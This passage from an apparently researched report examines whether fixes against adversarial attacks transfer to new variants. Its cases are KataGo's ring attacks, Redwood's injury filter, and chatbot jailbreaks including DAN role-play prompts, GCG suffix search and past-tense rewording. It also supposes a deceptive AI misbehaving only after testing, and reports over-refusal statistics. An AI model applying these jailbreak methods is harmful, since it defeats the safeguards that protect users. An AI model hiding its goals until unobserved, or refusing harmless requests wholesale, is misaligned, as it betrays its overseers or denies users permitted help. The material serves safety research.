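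Robustness also depends on the starting model. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 1,440 combinations of pretrained model, dataset and training method. All were trained against L∞ changes, then tested on those as well as on L1 and L2 changes and ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks, an older design that analyses an image starting from small neighbouring patches, often did best when pretrained on a large labelled dataset. More popular attention-based designs were generally less robust.

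Other defenses leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate detector to screen its inputs, as a guard classifier does for a chatbot. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on images from one attack algorithm and tested on seven others. After training on a simple gradient-based attack, it identified images from closely related attacks with 99.8% accuracy. On the least similar attack, it scored 84.4% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Testing only on the closely related attacks would have overstated how well the detector generalizes.

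Another approach, *purification*, tries to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. According to *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), purification works better against unseen perturbation types, while adversarial training works better against new attack methods that use the perturbation type it was trained on. *NAPPure* (2025) extends purification to blurring, warping and patches that cover part of the image, and reports a result 8.19% better than an earlier purifier on a sample of 512 ImageNet images.

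*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026) reviewed attempts to build one model that resists diverse attacks, including training on several types of attack, new training objectives, larger models and groups of models working together. According to the paper, the gains from all of these "remain limited", and the larger models and groups also need too much computing power to be practical.

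## A Go program retrained against a known losing pattern

After the developer of the Go program KataGo trained it on a trick that had beaten it, the program kept losing to versions of the trick that a beginner could learn to stop. A lack of similarity between the versions doesn't explain these losses, though it may explain why a classifier trained against one image distortion fails on another.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. KataGo is an open-source program that learned by playing against itself (*self-play*). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number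 of positions the program examines before each move. More visits make the program stronger but slower. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo's December 2023 network needs only 64 visits to play better than any human on record.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. It first learned to exploit KataGo's tendency to pass too early when playing without search. A game ends when both players pass, so the attacker passed next and won on points. The researchers then wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

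The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to repair. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could easily capture the small group first and prevent this. Instead, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. According to the researchers' project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's position can be hopeless for many moves while it still confidently predicts a win.

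This *cyclic attack* won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help.

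The ring itself seems to cause the network's errors. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in several positions by recolouring a single stone, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

### Repairs to KataGo

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began the official fix in December 2022. He started about 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. He chose the positions by hand and spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of empty points beside it. The fix targeted the technique, since the contrasts should teach the network when a ring of stones is in danger as well as how to answer one particular attacker. The share of these games later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

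By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, exposing a weakness that repeating the original test would have missed. The retrained attacker still used a ring, but at the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

The retrained attacker won 56% of its games against the unrepaired 2022 network. So the repair cut the original attack's success by 100% but the variant's by only about 16%, a fix transfer of 0.16. This is a harsh measure of the repair because the researchers trained the variant specifically to beat repaired networks. The two networks also differ in size.

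Tseng and colleagues tested two later networks with newly trained attackers. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
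| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo makes a needless move that lets the attacker capture two stones, and KataGo then needs to capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as an input, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule. To encourage a new strategy, the researchers had started training this attacker from an early version of the original one, saved before it learned to use rings.

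In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring attacker's at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues took the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for the equivalent of another 293 days on one GPU. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. They stopped training it while its results were still improving.

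The attackers' win rates at 4,096 visits rise from 47% to 75% over the three repaired networks. This doesn't mean the repairs made KataGo weaker, because each attacker was trained differently and a better one might have beaten the May 2023 network more often. The large-ring attacker also beats older networks, so the weakness it exploits was there before the last repair. Wu checked how older networks judge positions from the gift attack and found that they already had that weakness too.

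The repairs made the attack harder to carry out. Wang and colleagues needed more computing power for each percentage point of win rate against a repaired network than against the original. The Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to copy the December 2023 ring attack by hand against the network at 512 visits. But after studying the large-ring attacker's games, the expert beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024.

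### Nine rounds of attack and repair

The official repair may have failed because so few training games included rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore gave the problem much more weight in a procedure they call *iterated adversarial training*. They started with the unrepaired 2022 network and had it play 18% of its training games against the original attacker and the rest against itself. Then they trained the attacker to beat the repaired network, trained the network against the new attacker, and so on for nine rounds.

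Each new defender was trained to beat the latest attacker, and quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against it at 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, it typically beat all the earlier attackers too, probably because games from every previous round stayed in the training data. The repairs modestly weakened ordinary play. The unrepaired network won 66% of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits, but the defender was still far stronger than any human.

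The final defender also did well against the ring attacker, a variant absent from its training. That attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network but only 5% against this defender. A held-out test using that attacker would make the nine rounds of repair look successful.

The result was different in an adaptive test, for which the researchers trained the attacker once more, against the final defender. The attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training had used 26% as much computing as the defender's.

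The defender's total in that percentage includes KataGo's original training and the training of all the earlier attackers. The nine repairs themselves took only 282 GPU-days, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues see some hope in this, because if defending against any known attack takes little compute, a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure program. However, the developer also has to spend compute finding the attacks, and someone who wants to beat the finished program needs only one that the developer missed.

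The attackers trained in rounds five, six and eight did poorly at 16 visits or more, which could have misled a developer into thinking the repairs were starting to work. Yet the last attacker beat all nine defenders, including the three from those rounds. The researchers had trained two of the three earlier attackers only briefly, and they think all three had probably got stuck refining a mediocre strategy.

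To test whether an outsider could also beat the final defender without following every round, the researchers trained another attacker against that defender alone. It started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, but it still found a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. It also won 13% of games with no search of its own, so searching further ahead does not fully explain its wins.

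But at 4,096 visits, it won only 4% of games. The win rate of a third attacker, trained from the original one, fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. The original attacker had quickly become effective against the unrepaired network at high visits, so the nine rounds did protect against attackers with limited training. A developer still couldn't rely on extra search to make the program safe, because the attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits had trained against at most 512.

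More training might also have improved the two weaker attackers. Their progress had levelled off, but the original attacker had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that an attack has reached its limit.

### What changes between variants

The ring attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. In the second round, the attacker used a very large inside group. In the seventh and eighth, the attacks included spots where the two sides could keep recapturing single stones. The last attacker settled on a small diamond shape.

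Despite these differences, a person who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat the rest. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can make the right defensive moves virtually every time. These moves usually capture the inside group before the attacker completes the outer encirclement. But KataGo's networks seem to learn something narrower from the same examples. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues (2025) note that both the May 2024 network and the final defender remained vulnerable after training against many variants of the cyclic attack.

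It is therefore risky to use human judgement to decide which failures a technique-level fix should cover. Wu and the researchers could describe the technique exactly and produce any number of examples, yet the network's defence still did not generalise across the variants. Go should have been a favourable place to try this because it has two advantages that most chatbot developers lack. The rules limit what an attacker can do, and a move that defeats the attack is also a good move, so better defence need not make the program worse at its normal task.

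The attackers could query a fixed copy of the network as often as they liked, which not every real attacker can do. The developer of an online service can limit queries or update the defence while someone is probing it. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that adapt in this way.

### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which starts from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for larger groups. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, explains that a vision transformer might do better because it can process information from the whole board at once.

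Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program from scratch on games against itself. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it plays at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. The attack took more than four times as much computing as training the transformer, mainly because the transformer had trained so briefly.

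The transformer also misevaluated a ring on a small 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits the program evaluated the original position correctly, so more search corrected this mistake. The researchers conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve it. They also cite another group's convolutional-transformer hybrid, which handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable.

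Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays itself always faces an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way. If both sides misjudge rings, neither will exploit the other's mistake, and the training will not correct it. This would explain why people have also used cyclic attacks to beat several other leading Go programs trained in much the same way. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the experiments can't separate the effects of self-play from those of deep learning in general. A direct test would train a program against varied opponents and then search for ring attacks on it. Tseng and colleagues recommend such methods but did not try them.

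## A violence filter trained on failures found by people

The score at the end of a Go game shows whether an attack worked. With text, a person usually has to read and judge the output, so failures take longer to find and cost more to train on. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, took on a problem of this kind. It wanted to stop a language model that continues stories from ever writing a sentence in which someone gets hurt. The researchers chose injuries as a stand-in for a catastrophe because ordinary people can recognise an injury but nobody can define one in code.

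*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a generator with 2.7 billion weights that reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. The new sentence fails if its most natural reading introduces an injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than expected. Injury includes illness, death, and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

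Without changing the generator, the researchers trained a classifier with 304 million weights to score how likely each proposed sentence is to describe an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the filter discards the sentence and the generator writes another, up to 100 times.

Unlike the image researchers, Redwood set no limit on what an attacker could change. Attackers could write all four sentences, including a last sentence that the generator would have been unlikely to produce. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler gives two reasons. Limiting attackers to what the generator might plausibly write would have given them one more thing to keep track of. And if a future generator were itself trying to get something past the filter, it could choose what to write, so its past outputs would be a poor basis for predicting what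 it would produce.

### Three rounds of attacks

The researchers trained the first classifier, the baseline, on about 166,000 labelled examples. They then attacked the classifier in three rounds, retraining it after each. For every new example they added, they removed an ordinary one, so any difference between the classifiers came from the kind of training data and not the amount.

In the first round, contractors wrote stories on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a story if it scored below 5% and they thought it contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 rewrote the contractors' stories with new names and details, and people labelled the rewrites that the classifier had accepted. This produced 12,514 more examples cheaply, though only about a fifth of them contained an injury.

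For the third round, the researchers built a tool to speed up the search. It showed the contractor a violent passage and highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score. Clicking a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor had to pick replacements that left the injury in place. In one recorded session, the contractor used suggested and handwritten edits to lower the score from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes. This round added 4,904 examples.

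Redwood also tried to automate the attacks by training a language model to write passages on which two classifiers disagreed. But the classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly flagged a harmless passage, and the model's output became repetitive. Ziegler told AXRP that the main obstacle was the lack of an automatic way to check whether an altered passage still contained an injury. If another model could check this reliably, Redwood should have used that model as the filter.

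### What a strict threshold cost

A filter that rejected everything would never let an injury through, so the researchers also measured how much filtering reduced the quality of the writing. They showed contractors pairs of unfiltered sentences continuing the same story and asked which was better. They used the answers to estimate, for any threshold, how often people would prefer the filtered generator's sentence to the unfiltered generator's. Ties counted as half, so 50% meant no loss of quality. They chose the strictest threshold at which they were confident the figure was above 48%.

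The filter discards a sentence if the classifier gives it more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. It rejects roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. Even so, when raters compared filtered and unfiltered sentences on 5,000 new prompts, they preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time.

Over-refusal on this scale barely reduced the quality of the stories, because the generator can try again and a story can continue in many acceptable ways. It would ruin most chatbots, because someone who asks a specific question usually needs one particular answer. Ziegler agreed in the interview that such caution would probably reduce quality more in a task with less freedom. He also said the quality test was perhaps too easy, since it covered only the next sentence.

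### Failures on ordinary text and minutes per failure

Ziegler and colleagues measured how often the filter failed on ordinary stories and how long people needed to make it fail. For the first measure, they collected 100,033 new examples from the story archive and the generator, and 2,447 of them contained an injury. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
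|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated share of filtered sentences with an injury | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes to find a failure, without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Counting the missed injuries could understate how often the whole system fails. After a prompt set in the middle of a battle, the filter may accept only one sentence in 20, so the generator makes about 20 attempts and the classifier has about 20 chances to miss an injury. The researchers therefore estimated *a*, the share of sentences the filter accepts after each prompt, and weighted each example by 1/*a*.

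On ordinary text, three rounds of attacks and retraining made no measurable difference. Without a filter, 2.4% of sentences contained an injury, and the baseline classifier with its strict threshold had already cut this about 800-fold before any adversarial training. Ziegler said in the interview that this was unsurprising in hindsight. The contractors' examples look quite unlike ordinary fan fiction, so training on them does not necessarily help the classifier with ordinary text.

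The test also had little room to show an improvement. If a classifier misses two injuries on average in a sample of this size, it will miss none about 14% of the time by chance (*e*⁻²), so even a perfect final score would have been weak evidence that the training had worked. The four passages that at least one classifier missed were also mostly ambiguous. The researchers judged only one clearly injurious, and only the final classifier caught it.

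Measuring how long contractors took to find failures gave a clearer result. Over 14 days, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without saying which one it was. Other contractors confirmed that the passages from successful attacks contained injuries. The researchers then divided the total time spent attacking each classifier with the tool by the number of successful attacks. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The training doubled the time per failure with or without it.

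The two measures differ so much because a person looking for failures doesn't sample ordinary text. At a rate of 0.003%, someone reading filtered sentences would find an injury about once in 33,000, which would take about 46 hours at five seconds a sentence. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. The time also depends heavily on whether the attacker has the tool. With it, contractors broke the repaired classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 they needed to break the baseline without it.

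Ziegler loosely relates the measures to two ways an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' goals might betray them. It could wait for a clear sign that testing is over, so a developer would want to know how it behaves on strange inputs chosen by an attacker. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that the misbehavior would probably not show up in testing but would in widespread use. Only a very low failure rate on ordinary inputs would protect against that.

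### Who did the searching

The contractors tested the classifier with the same methods that had produced its training data, so the doubling doesn't show how well the fix protects against new techniques. Ziegler told AXRP that the contractors used a handful of strategies and that others almost certainly exist. Surge AI, which supplied contractors, similarly reports that the simplest tricks failed, but that after much experimentation its team found several that worked and then explored variations on them.

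Some protection carried over between rounds. People using the tool took longer to fool each successive classifier, including the two that Redwood had trained before the tool-assisted round. The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier ones. But passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so the remaining weaknesses had mostly been there from the start, as with KataGo's larger rings.

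The passages that fooled later classifiers also tended to be mild. One researcher rated the severity of ten passages per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found that the worst cases became less serious as training progressed. The worst passage that fooled the baseline mentioned a character's lost hand, while the worst that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. The mildness was partly due to a labelling mistake. A misunderstanding with a supplier removed the contractors' intended "unsure" option from the test, so many borderline passages counted as injuries. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial passages, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

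Adversarial training had not removed all the serious failures, although these results suggested that only debatable ones remained. One of Redwood's own researchers, using the same tool but different tactics, took about an hour to find a passage in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The contractors had rarely produced anything so blatant, so the average of 26 minutes is weak evidence of how long it takes to find a serious failure.

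### The reassessment

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote that Redwood had announced the results too positively and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. The team had aimed to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. Another blatant failure took about 40 minutes to find, and the classifier gave it only a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Ziegler didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training can't work, since the team's own choices could explain the weak results.

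A follow-up test suggests that the classifier had learned little about violence from the attacks. With the threshold at 50%, it classed as harmless more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages held back from training, although most of them described injuries. At the strict threshold of 0.2%, it missed very few. The training had evidently raised the scores of such passages enough to cross the strict threshold, but had not taught the classifier to identify them as violent. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing features of the contractors' writing.

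The classifier's size probably contributed. It was small even in 2022 and is tiny by current standards, and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better. Attackers have since needed far longer to defeat newer chatbot filters. Redwood's absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but its way of measuring progress is still useful. Timing how long people took to find failures revealed an improvement that 100,000 labelled examples could not. A developer who copied this method could get a more informative result by using searchers who had not helped produce the training data, and by separately timing the search for serious failures.

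It is also hard to say what a good result would have been in 2022. Nate Thomas, a co-author, thinks the right comparison is with other text models trained on examples that people wrote to fool them. He had tried only one, a Meta classifier that labels text as positive or negative, and it seemed substantially less robust than Redwood's. But this is only his impression, and Meta's model was built for a different task.

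In the post, Ziegler partly blames the instructions. Redwood had asked contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, which encouraged them to write passages that barely qualified. Rewarding severity would have produced training examples closer to the failures that mattered most. The team had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could keep reusing tactics that worked. Retraining on many small batches would have forced them to look for new ones. Even that might not have been enough, since KataGo was still vulnerable to another ring attack after nine rounds of retraining.

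Ziegler also regretted defining injury so broadly. He told AXRP that he would now test against a narrow definition of the failure and train against a wider one, to leave a safety margin. A passage that only hinted at an old wound would then be useful for training but wouldn't count as a failure in the test.

His last objection was to the task. The classifier could fail because it didn't understand a scene, and using a larger model might fix that without researchers learning much about AI systems that cause harm because they are capable. He would have preferred to train the generator itself and count only vividly described injuries as failures. A weak generator would then almost never fail, and one skilled enough to describe an injury vividly should be able to learn not to. For its next experiments, Redwood chose much simpler tasks in which a program can recognise a failure, so it could test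 attacks and training methods without waiting for people to label the results.

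## Public chatbots, 2022–2025: jailbreaks blocked and found again

Redwood timed every attack on its filter and knew what it had changed between versions, but outsiders rarely have either kind of information about public chatbots. Companies fix these chatbots while people are using them, and users may learn of a fix only when a jailbreak stops working. Four episodes between 2022 and 2025 provide enough evidence to judge roughly how well the fixes protected against new variants.

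### Role-play prompts, from December 2022

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began sharing long prompts that told it to play a character with no rules. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now". For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted over the following year on Reddit, Discord and other sites, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

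The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by wording and took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricts, and also tested 129 prompts from smaller groups. They then compared three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates. GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. The table shows the share of questions the model answered.

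| Version | No jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Small groups, average | Small groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because the questions include subjects such as political lobbying, where the model usually answered without any jailbreak. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of questions asked directly and 52% with an average jailbreak.

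The June update made almost no difference. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days. The November update, however, cut the average success rate of the 55 prompts by 85%, and 39 of them then worked less than 10% of the time.

OpenAI didn't say what it had changed, but Shen and colleagues infer that it had added a safeguard against jailbreak prompts. In November, the model was about four times as likely to answer a forbidden question without a jailbreak prompt as with one. It even refused to add 1 and 1 if the question came with one of the blocked prompts. The safeguard was apparently triggered by the prompt, not the question, since the model answered forbidden questions asked directly as often as before.

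This safeguard was vulnerable to rewording, as expected of one that reacts to wording. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised their average success rate from 10.3% to 34.4%. Adding random typos to 5% of the words raised it to 38.8%. With typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt worked 85.7% of the time. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's success rate.

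Assuming the typos would not have weakened the prompts against the June version, the update cut success by 85% on the original wording and by 42% on the misspelled wording. About half of the protection therefore remained after a trivial change, so the fix was close to the instance level. The update also cut success by 74% for prompts from the smaller groups, but OpenAI may have collected those prompts too, so this isn't clear evidence of transfer.

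### Automatically generated strings, July 2023

People had to write and refine the role-play prompts by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the work. The method adds a string of odd-looking text to the end of a forbidden request to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that begins this way tends to carry on and give the forbidden answer. To find the string, a program uses the model's weights to estimate which small changes would make agreement more likely. It tests a batch of these changes, keeps the best and repeats this hundreds of times.

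The search requires access to a model's weights, so the researchers ran it on openly available models and then tried the resulting strings on commercial ones. They tested 388 harmful requests not used in the search, and counted a request as a success if any of four strings worked. The success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude 2. GPT-3.5's rate may be high partly because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

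The researchers warned the companies before publishing. They printed some of their strings and held back others, according to The New York Times (2023). WIRED reported about a week after publication that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had blocked the published strings. But Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the team had thousands of such strings.

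This was an instance-level fix, and it gave little protection against anyone who could run the search again. Kolter compared the weakness to a buffer overflow, the type of bug that Apple only partly repaired in iOS, but he said he knew of no way to patch the chatbots. On their website, Zou and colleagues doubt that companies will ever block such attacks completely.

GCG still works for an attacker who has the model's weights. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published. It also finds that strings made for one model transfer poorly to others. Some reported success rates are too high because researchers often score an attack by the first words of the reply, and a model can begin by agreeing and then give nothing harmful.

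### Requests in the past tense, July 2024

By 2024, jailbreak strings developed on Vicuna had almost stopped working against OpenAI's newer models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, measured a success rate of 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% on GPT-4o. They take this as a sign that developers can patch known attacks in later models. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have less in common with Vicuna than GPT-3.5 Turbo does.

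GPT-4o was still vulnerable to a far simpler change, which was to ask how people had done something harmful in the past instead of how to do it. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests this way, up to 20 times each, and counted a request as a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful. They repeated the experiment with the future tense.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
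|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

A single past-tense rewrite worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. A stricter judge lowered GPT-4o's overall rate from 88% to 65% and Claude's from 53% to 25%, but under every judge, past-tense requests worked far more often than direct ones.

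R2D2's result is the most relevant to whether fixes transfer to new attacks. Its developers had adversarially trained it against the string-generating method of 2023, yet past-tense requests succeeded against it more often than against any other model tested. It was also the weakest model against direct requests, so general weakness may explain part of the result.

Refusal training usually carries over to other languages, so its failure on requests reworded in the past tense is surprising. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as less harmful than questions about the future. The attack worked less often on requests for harassment and sexual content, perhaps because they contain more obvious warning words.

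About two months after the study first appeared, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. Rewording requests in the past tense still worked for 78% of them, though many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. OpenAI had also added a filter in front of its o1 models. The filter blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

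The researchers tried their own fix on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took half of the 100 requests, made 394 past-tense versions and paired each with a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations in different proportions, trained a separate model on each mixture and tested it on the other half of the requests. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless but borderline requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

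| Share of refusals in the training mixture | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Removing the failure was easy, but the first model to reach a 0% failure rate refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Every mixture had the same number of refusal examples, so the difference in over-refusal comes from the number of ordinary conversations. The mixture with 2% refusal examples had about 19,000 ordinary conversations, and the one with 30% had only about 900. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the trade-off further. Even the 2% mixture did better on both measures than the unmodified Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests.

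This fix worked at the level of the technique, because it held for harmful requests that were absent from the training. The experiment measured only direct and past-tense requests, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model would refuse harmful requests phrased in the future tense or as role-play. It would also be useful to know how the model answers ordinary questions about history, since those most resemble the requests it learned to refuse.

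### Government testing of ChatGPT agent, 2025

In the first three episodes, outsiders studied chatbots that were already public. In 2025 OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attack GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent before release. ChatGPT agent can carry out tasks on the web. The work ran from May to August and focused on biological misuse, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards.

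The institute found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all of them before releasing the agent in July, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. A universal attack works across many forbidden requests, so blocking one properly takes at least a technique-level fix. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which summarizes OpenAI's own account, mentions more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the institute, some of which led to engineering fixes or to policy or classifier changes.

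This repair is better documented than most from 2025, but the accounts don't show which change addressed which attack, how well the seven patches stopped variants, or how long they held. The arrangement was still better than waiting for public reports, because the institute could attack the repaired system again before any user could.

### What the public record leaves out

Companies usually disclose even less than this. In January 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued a notice about a ChatGPT jailbreak. Cullen writes in the notice that OpenAI had mitigated the problem, but the company's statement describes only its general commitment to safety. Dave Kuszmar, who had reported that jailbreak, later reported another that affected several companies' chatbots, and Jacob Liddle reported a third. Cullen writes only that the companies "have altered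 services" in response, so outsiders can't tell whether a company blocked a phrase or retrained its model.

SecurityWeek concluded that OpenAI had patched two GPT-4o jailbreaks because its reporters could not reproduce them. That is weak evidence, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. In the past-tense study, 43% of first attempts on GPT-4o failed, although the attack eventually worked on most requests.

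Failed repairs are much more likely to make the news than successful ones, because someone who breaks a repaired chatbot has something to publish, while someone who tries for a week and fails usually doesn't. Security companies also have a commercial reason to announce jailbreaks. Two startups reported breaking GPT-5 within about a day of its release in August 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). One of them, NeuralTrust, combined storytelling with a method it had introduced in late June. This shows that a variant of a published method still worked, but not how many other methods the company tried without success.

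The record also omits private jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to spread their prompts, so that companies would not notice the prompts. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. So public reports probably exaggerate how often fixes fail against publicised attacks, and omit some attacks that no company has tried to block.

A fix at one company also does not protect users of another company's chatbot. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, jailbreaks that other developers had patched long before still worked on it, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*. An attacker who only wants the forbidden answer may find it easier to switch chatbots than to find a new jailbreak.

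Xander Davies of UK AISI says in *State of Jailbreaks* that outsiders find the subject hard to follow because company documents, academic papers and social media posts conflict. Shen and colleagues' comparison of three versions avoids much of this problem, because they ran the same prompts on each version and reported those that stopped working. Controlled tests of fast repair avoid more of it, because the researchers also choose which attacks the defence is given.

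### Models released in 2026

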